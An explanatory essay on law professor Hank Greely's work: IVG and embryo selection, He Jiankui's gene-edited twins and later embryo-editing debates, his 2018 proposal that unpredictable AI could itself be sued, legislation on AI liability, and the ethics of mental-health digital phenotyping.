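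In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different method. The researchers replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with that of a skin cell, then made the egg discard about half of the chromosomes. They fertilized 82 of these eggs. About 9% reached the stage at which a clinic might transfer an embryo, and these had abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt uses up a donated egg, so even a perfected version would not easily supply 100 embryos.

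Embryo testing has moved faster. Companies now sell whole-genome tests of IVF embryos, along with scores that combine many small genetic effects to estimate the risk of common diseases or even to predict intelligence. Greely told Samorodnitsky that he thought an early version, which read only selected points in the genome, was awful. A 2019 paper in *Cell*, "Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility", estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average of the batch. More accurate scores would increase that gain. More embryos would also increase it, but not proportionally. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above, so ten times as many embryos would increase the gain by only about two-thirds.

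Greely's forecast has until 2056 to come true, and his claim that infertile people would be the first to want IVG seems likely to hold. But the forecast also depends on healthy, fertile couples changing how they conceive soon after a technique that does not yet exist becomes available. According to the Aspen Institute, Greely once joked that there will always be teenagers in back seats, meaning that some children will still be conceived through sex.

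### He Jiankui's experiment

Editing an embryo, unlike selecting one, can give a child DNA that neither parent has. The usual tool is CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier adapted in 2012 from a defense that microbes use against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides a protein to a matching stretch of DNA, which the protein cuts. The cell then repairs the cut, often badly enough to disable the gene, though scientists can also supply a new sequence for the cell to copy. Editing embryos, eggs or sperm is called germline editing, and the changes can pass to later generations. Two common problems are cuts in the wrong place and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells are changed.

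In March 2015 Greely joined Doudna and 16 others in a statement in *Science*, "A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification". They strongly discouraged anyone from trying to make a baby from an edited embryo while scientists and the public discussed the risks, but supported research. "Don't edit the human germ line", published in *Nature* that month, went further and called on scientists to agree not to modify human reproductive cells at all. It warned that a public outcry could also damage work on treatments whose genetic changes patients could not pass on to their children.

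On November 25, 2018, just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, He Jiankui said he had "removed the doorway" through which the virus enters cells, a protein made by the CCR5 gene.

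In *CRISPR People*, Greely condemns He Jiankui's experiment as reckless, immoral and illegal. The science was poor. Some people naturally resist HIV because both their copies of the CCR5 gene are missing 32 DNA letters, but He Jiankui did not reproduce that deletion. He made new changes whose effects nobody had studied, and one of the twins kept a normal copy of the gene, so she probably gained no real protection. There were also signs of mosaicism. The girls faced unknown risks for almost no benefit, because clinics already had reliable ways to stop a father from passing on HIV.

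The consent form was also inadequate. It described the project as AIDS vaccine development, so the parents who signed it would hardly have understood from it that they were taking part in the first attempt to make gene-edited babies. He Jiankui also worked in secret. According to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*, Chinese rules already prohibited what he did. A Chinese court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics review documents, and he spent three years in prison.

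Despite the secrecy, several foreign scientists, including some at Stanford, had heard about He's plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none spoke out publicly. Greely argued that, besides condemning one man after the fact, scientists had to accept a duty to report dangerous experiments and needed somewhere to report them. The proposal is sensible, but it would work only if whoever received a report could act on it, and an American professor had no obvious official in China to call.

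The summit's organizers condemned the experiment but also said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" toward clinical trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Charpentier and other prominent scientists soon called for a moratorium on heritable editing instead. They have learned little about safety from He's experiment. Zimmer (2026) reports that it led to three children, whom He describes as healthy, but no one has independently evaluated them.

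### When selection is not enough

Greely does not think germline editing is wrong in itself. In his view, there is no single human genome to protect, because everyone's is different and every child is born with new mutations. Medicine changes the human germline too, by keeping alive people who would once have died before having children. If editing were safe and nobody forced it on parents, he would treat it much like other reproductive technology.

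Greely sees few good uses for editing embryos, though, because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by selecting embryos without it. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, such as the one for cystic fibrosis, on average three in four embryos will not have the disease. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant gene, such as the one for Huntington's disease, half the embryos will be free of it. Selection fails only when every embryo would have the disease, as happens when both parents have cystic fibrosis or one parent has two copies of the Huntington's gene. Such couples are rare.

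Not everyone agrees that this settles the matter. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* considers two possible advantages of editing over selection. First, an older couple may have only two or three embryos, all affected, and editing might save one. IVG would solve that problem by supplying more embryos, so the case against editing in Greely's second book is stronger if the forecast in his first comes true. Second, as the woman at his conference pointed out, editing could give the same child a life without the disease, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. This matters a great deal to parents who care about the fate of each embryo.

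Another objection is about who decides. In 2021 Greely debated CRISPR with Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society who has argued that scientists should not set the terms of the question by asking only when editing will be safe enough. Greely partly agrees, and has said that Easy PGD should not be left solely to law professors, bioethicists and doctors. But his own test for editing is whether it is safe and free of coercion, which leaves little for the public to decide once experts are satisfied.

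### Embryo editing since 2025

In January 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues used mathematical models in a *Nature* paper to argue that changing a fairly small number of DNA variants in an embryo could, in theory, greatly reduce its risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's, diabetes and other common conditions. They were proposing a much larger role for editing, which directly challenged Greely's view because selection is limited to the variants that the parents already have.

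Shai Carmi, a geneticist who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on IQ scores, replied in the same journal with Greely and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell. In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), they accepted that the reductions were possible in theory but argued that the risks were considerable and the benefits uncertain. The models depend on knowledge of which variants cause disease, which is often unclear because people inherit neighboring variants together. A variant can also have more than one effect. People without a working CCR5 gene, for example, resist HIV but are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. Each additional edit also adds to the risk of damaging the embryo.

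Investors were less cautious. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left Oregon Health & Science University in 2025 to help start an embryo-editing company, told Undark (2026) that for six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the technique toward the clinic, and then several companies appeared at once. Greely told NPR in 2025 that Silicon Valley's motto of moving fast and breaking things was especially dangerous here, because the things it would break are babies. American companies also face a legal obstacle, since Congress has repeatedly barred the FDA since late 2015 from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

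The technique has improved. In September 2026 Dieter Egli's team published a study in *Nature* of base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that the researchers edited one-cell embryos and followed them for six or seven days. In some experiments every edit succeeded and the embryos seemed to develop normally, but in others the editing caused unpredictable changes. The method is not safe enough for patients. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticized news coverage of an earlier draft of the study for making embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than it was.

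In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) oppose heritable editing for at least the next ten years, partly because they see no medical need for it. Base editing may eventually resolve Greely's safety objections, but it would not greatly increase the number of couples who need heritable editing.

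## How Greely came to write on artificial intelligence, and what he argued

In 2014 Greely told Gitschier that the singularity was "total and complete bullshit". He meant the idea that nanotechnology, computing and biotechnology would soon let people upload their brains and live forever, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. The idea failed the first of his four steps, the test of scientific plausibility. Other people use "singularity" for the point at which machines become able to improve themselves without human help, but Greely was talking about immortality, so his remark is weak evidence of what he expected from artificial intelligence. He had already worked with a simple form of artificial intelligence in his 2010 memory experiment, which used a machine-learning program to sort brain scans.

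He came to the legal questions through two conferences. In January 2017 the *UC Davis Law Review* held a symposium called "Future-Proofing Law", and its breadth gave him the idea of comparing brains, machines and edited organisms. That March he wrote a short version for a UCLA conference on agency, autonomy and accountability in AI and neuroscience. The full essay, *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, CRISPR — and Dogs and Cats* (Greely, 2018), followed a year later. In it he warns readers that he knows "very little" about AI and robots or the law on them. He had never taught torts or criminal law, the courses most concerned with responsibility. Ryan Calo, a law professor who specializes in robots, gave him an impromptu tutorial on a draft. AI takes up about seven of the 28 pages, and the rest is about pets, people and genetically modified organisms, which he called his main scholarly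 interest at the time.

### Trespassing pets

For more than thirty years, Greely had told his property law students that dog owners are generally liable when their animals trespass but that cat owners in some places are not. He got this from a note in a casebook and used it to set up a joke about cats owning their masters. For the essay, he asked his research assistant, James Rathmell, to find out whether it was true.

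In 1926 an English court excused the owner of a cat that had attacked a neighbor's prize pigeons, because the owner had no reason to think the cat was vicious. A student writing in the *Cornell Law Quarterly* soon afterwards expected the rule to disappear, but the few American courts that have faced the question since have mostly sided with cat owners. Dog owners often have to pay, under leash laws or statutes that protect cattle. Greely suggests two reasons for the difference: cats are harder to control, since hardly anyone can leash one or keep it in a yard, and they are unlikely to do much damage. Keepers of dangerous wild animals, such as tigers, are strictly liable, so a victim does not have to prove the keeper was careless.

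Greely turns this into a general rule about accountability for harm, which he defines broadly to include lawsuits, criminal punishment and moral blame. If people can fully predict or control something, its creator or controller should be accountable for what it does. As it becomes harder to predict and control, accountability shifts from the creator to the thing itself, although the creator may keep some. The rule also considers danger, so the creator of something very dangerous may be accountable even when it is hard to predict or control.

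Greely applies the rule to people before machines. Researchers have made monkeys move their arms by stimulating their brains, and if someone did this to a person, nobody would blame the person for the movement. Children begin life almost entirely under their parents' control and become accountable as they grow harder to predict. But Greely could find very few adults whose behavior is perfectly predictable or controlled, and he admits the rule has little practical effect on adults today.

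He also suspects that the physical state of the brain determines everything people do, which would make everyone predictable in principle. To avoid excusing everyone, he asks whether anyone can actually predict what a person will do. The same test works for AI, because a programmer could in theory trace every calculation behind an AI's decision without having been able to foresee it.

Greely's rule has an uncomfortable implication for parents who edit a child's DNA, a subject of his books. Editing may make the child's characteristics more predictable, and the rule suggests that the parents would then be more accountable for how the child behaves. Greely asks whether parents who deliberately chose an embryo with Brunner syndrome, a rare genetic condition linked to aggression and sometimes violence, would be like people who keep a tiger, but he leaves the question open.

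Pets are weak support for this rule. The example supports only the part that makes the creator liable for less, because when a cat's owner escapes liability, the cat does not become liable instead, and the man whose pigeons it killed bears the loss. Danger also seems to matter more than control, since a tiger is at least as hard to control as a cat, yet its keeper must pay for all the harm it does.

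### Suing the machine

Greely uses "robot" for any programmable machine that can work at least partly without moment-to-moment human control. This includes a microwave oven, which can be set to run on high for sixty seconds and then stop. Nobody would hold a working microwave accountable, because it does what its user sets it to do. If the oven is faulty, the manufacturer is responsible. A user who sets it for too long is responsible for the damage, much as an employer is liable for what employees do on the job.

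Greely thinks an AI that people cannot predict is more like an independent contractor. A company that hires a contractor is not usually liable for physical harm the contractor causes, so the victim has to sue the contractor. By analogy, someone harmed by an unpredictable AI could sue the AI. Greely answers "I think so" when he asks himself whether he is really proposing this.

Greely cites two precedents. A corporation is an artificial person that can own property, lose lawsuits and pay fines. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship involved in an accident and sell it to pay the victims, which helps when the owner is hard to sue. The American government brings similar cases against other property, with names such as *United States v. One 1980 Rolls Royce*.

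Greely suggests that the law could forbid anyone to use an AI until it had enough assets or insurance to cover its plausible debts, much as states require car insurance. Court orders might be easier to enforce against an AI than against a person, because a programmer could add code that made it comply. He even imagines punishing an AI by putting it in a situation it found unpleasant, if it turned out to be capable of that.

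Makers would usually be liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and not for every mistake their AI made. Greely bases this on how the law treats hospitals. Most doctors on an American hospital's staff are independent contractors, so the hospital does not automatically pay for their mistakes, but it is liable if it carelessly admitted a bad doctor to its staff or kept one on. Greely thinks this rule is especially appropriate when victims can already collect from the AI. For sensitive or dangerous uses, he would allow strict liability, as with the tiger.

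### An invented misdiagnosis

To see how these rules would work together, suppose a clinic uses an AI to examine photographs of moles, and the AI tells a patient that a melanoma is harmless. The cancer spreads before anyone catches the mistake, and her losses come to $2 million. The law requires the AI to carry $1 million of insurance.

The patient first sues the AI. Greely does not specify what she would have to prove, but if the law treated the AI like a doctor, she would need to show that a reasonably careful diagnostician would have recognized the melanoma. If she wins, the insurer pays her $1 million. To recover the rest, she has to show that the maker was negligent, perhaps because it ignored reports that the AI missed melanomas on dark skin. She could make a similar claim against the clinic for choosing the AI. If both were careful, she bears the other $1 million herself, unless a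 court decides that diagnosis is a dangerous use, in which case the maker owes her the money even if it was careful.

The patient's chances of compensation therefore depend mostly on how much insurance the law requires and which uses count as dangerous, and Greely settles neither. Making the AI a defendant matters less, because someone else, probably the maker or the clinic, has to buy its insurance and could hold the policy in its own name. In practice, it would mainly limit how much a careful maker can lose. The comparison with ships is also weaker than it looks, because a ship is valuable and a court can hold it in port. Seizing one copy of a program would raise little money and leave the other copies running.

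Disputes over medical chatbots have begun to reach the courts. Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?* describes a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, filed in July 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging the "unauthorized practice of medicine" through ChatGPT. Meghan O'Connor, a health lawyer, told MedCity News (2026) that it will probably take years of litigation to settle who is liable when a chatbot harms a patient. She thinks a company's disclaimers may not protect it if its marketing encouraged people to treat the answers as a diagnosis. She discussed the liability of the developer, the patient and the health care provider, but not of the chatbot itself.

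### How the prediction has fared

Greely described the essay as "in some respects, a prediction" about how Americans would want to assign accountability, given what he thinks they believe. He was not recommending a policy and did not examine its effects, though his suggestions about insurance and negligence sound like recommendations.

He did not claim to be original either. He drafted the AI section knowing little of what other scholars had written, then learned that most, and possibly all, of his conclusions were already in print. Rathmell gave him a memo on 32 articles and books. In 1981 Sam Lehman-Wilzig, an Israeli political scientist, had listed seven ways the law might treat an AI that causes harm: as a product, a dangerous animal, a slave, a person of diminished capacity, a child, an agent or a legal person. Lehman-Wilzig left the choice to future generations. Greely's rule offers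 a way to choose, because a machine could move from product to agent to person as it became less predictable. But others had already suggested that liability should change as AI does, so his main contribution is probably the comparison with biology.

The idea of AI personhood also already had critics. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" who would pay for the damage they caused. Experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected the available legal models. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, which they considered absurd, and that one with the status of a company would still need people to represent and direct it. Greely cites the letter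 in a footnote but does not answer it.

The objection about what robots can do has weakened as AI has improved, but the objection about companies is still strong. Greely points out that a corporation's officers can go to prison on its behalf, while an AI has no officers. The law could require every AI to have a responsible human, but that person would then face the threat of punishment, and suing them directly would be simpler.

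Lawmakers have mostly gone the other way. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. When the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one if the victim shows it is likely. In the invented case, a European patient could therefore claim her whole loss from the maker without proving negligence, though she would still have to establish a defect.

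Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These may not rule out Greely's scheme completely, because a ship can be a defendant without being a person. A California law that took effect in January 2026 is harder to reconcile with it. The law bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, whereas under Greely's rule autonomy is a reason to move accountability from the maker to the machine.

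So far, these laws count against his prediction. Their sponsors seem to think that a company that releases something it cannot predict should answer for the results, as the keeper of a tiger would. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, also focuses on the creators, and proposes that engineers should need licenses to build commercial AI and should set and enforce professional standards. Sharma observes that plaintiffs have had little success suing technology companies. Greely's scheme has the same problem, because it relies on victims to sue after the harm has happened.

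### Phones that monitor mental health

Greely has also worked with colleagues on AI in medicine, mainly on digital phenotyping, which means inferring a person's health, especially mental health, from data that phones and other devices gather. A program might use someone's typing, voice or movements to predict a relapse of depression or an episode of psychosis. *Data mining for health* (Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the ethical problems. Greely wrote it with four co-authors, including people from Mindstrong Health, a company in the field.

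Few people think of data such as their typing as medical information, and American medical privacy law does not necessarily protect what a consumer app infers from such data. Consent is difficult partly because a patient who agrees to monitoring while well may object during an episode of psychosis. The results are also hard to explain because the programs change as they learn from new data, so a list of the factors behind one prediction could soon be out of date.

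Martinez-Martin and colleagues asked whether an app that detects a high risk of suicide should have the same duty as a medical professional to report it. They also warned that when the software makes a mistake, it may not be clear whether clinicians, institutions or manufacturers are accountable. They did not list the software itself among the parties that might be accountable, although Greely had proposed suing AI directly in an essay published the same year.

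In a later study, *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (2021), Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho tried to find out what experts could agree on. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's answers. They invited 28 people, interviewed 24, and then surveyed 20 in one round and 17 in the next. In the final round, panelists rated how necessary and feasible each recommendation was. The researchers counted 80% agreement as strong and 70% as moderate.

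The panel strongly agreed that 21 of the study's 24 recommendations were necessary, but reached strong agreement on the feasibility of only 9. Under the recommendations, developers should measure how often a tool gives false alarms or misses real cases, and keep checking it after release. An independent group should review each project's ethics from early on. Consent forms should explain, at a sixth-grade reading level, what data a tool collects and what it can infer, and users should be able to refuse to share their data with third parties. Developers should look for bias at every stage. The researchers cited a review of 130 FDA-approved AI medical devices, of which only 17 had reported results for different demographic groups.

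The panel agreed most strongly on broad statements, and this agreement concealed some disputes. The panel approved sharing raw data without consent if the data identified nobody, but one panelist objected that raw data can never be truly anonymous. Patients also had little influence. The researchers contacted eight people with a diagnosis of mental illness, and only two took part. If both had opposed a recommendation in the final round, it could still have passed with 88%. On accountability, the panel made two recommendations, early ethics review and better training for review boards. Neither settles who should pay when a tool makes a mistake, a question the 2018 paper had raised.

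### Little on AI since

Greely seems to have written little about AI since the 2018 essay, and public statements by him on the subject from 2023 to 2026 are hard to find. His April 2025 CV from Stanford Law School lists dozens of later publications, on subjects including immunity certificates and research on space travelers, and none has artificial intelligence in its title. An undated Novel Beings profile, *Professor Hank Greely*, includes "quasi-life" and how people should think about it among his interests. The word could cover an AI, but most of his recent work on strange new entities has been about biological ones, such as brain organoids and animals with human cells.

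His most relevant later article is probably "Governing Emerging Technologies—Looking Forward with Horizon Scanning and Looking Back with Technology Audits" (August 2022). Horizon scanning means looking for new technologies early enough to prepare for them, and a technology audit checks what a technology has done since people began using it. Greely had suggested a similar combination for genetically modified organisms in the 2018 essay. Regulators would assess an organism's risks and benefits before anyone released it, and would have ways to control unexpected effects and compensate people for harm. Governments could do the same for AI without deciding whether a machine can be a defendant.
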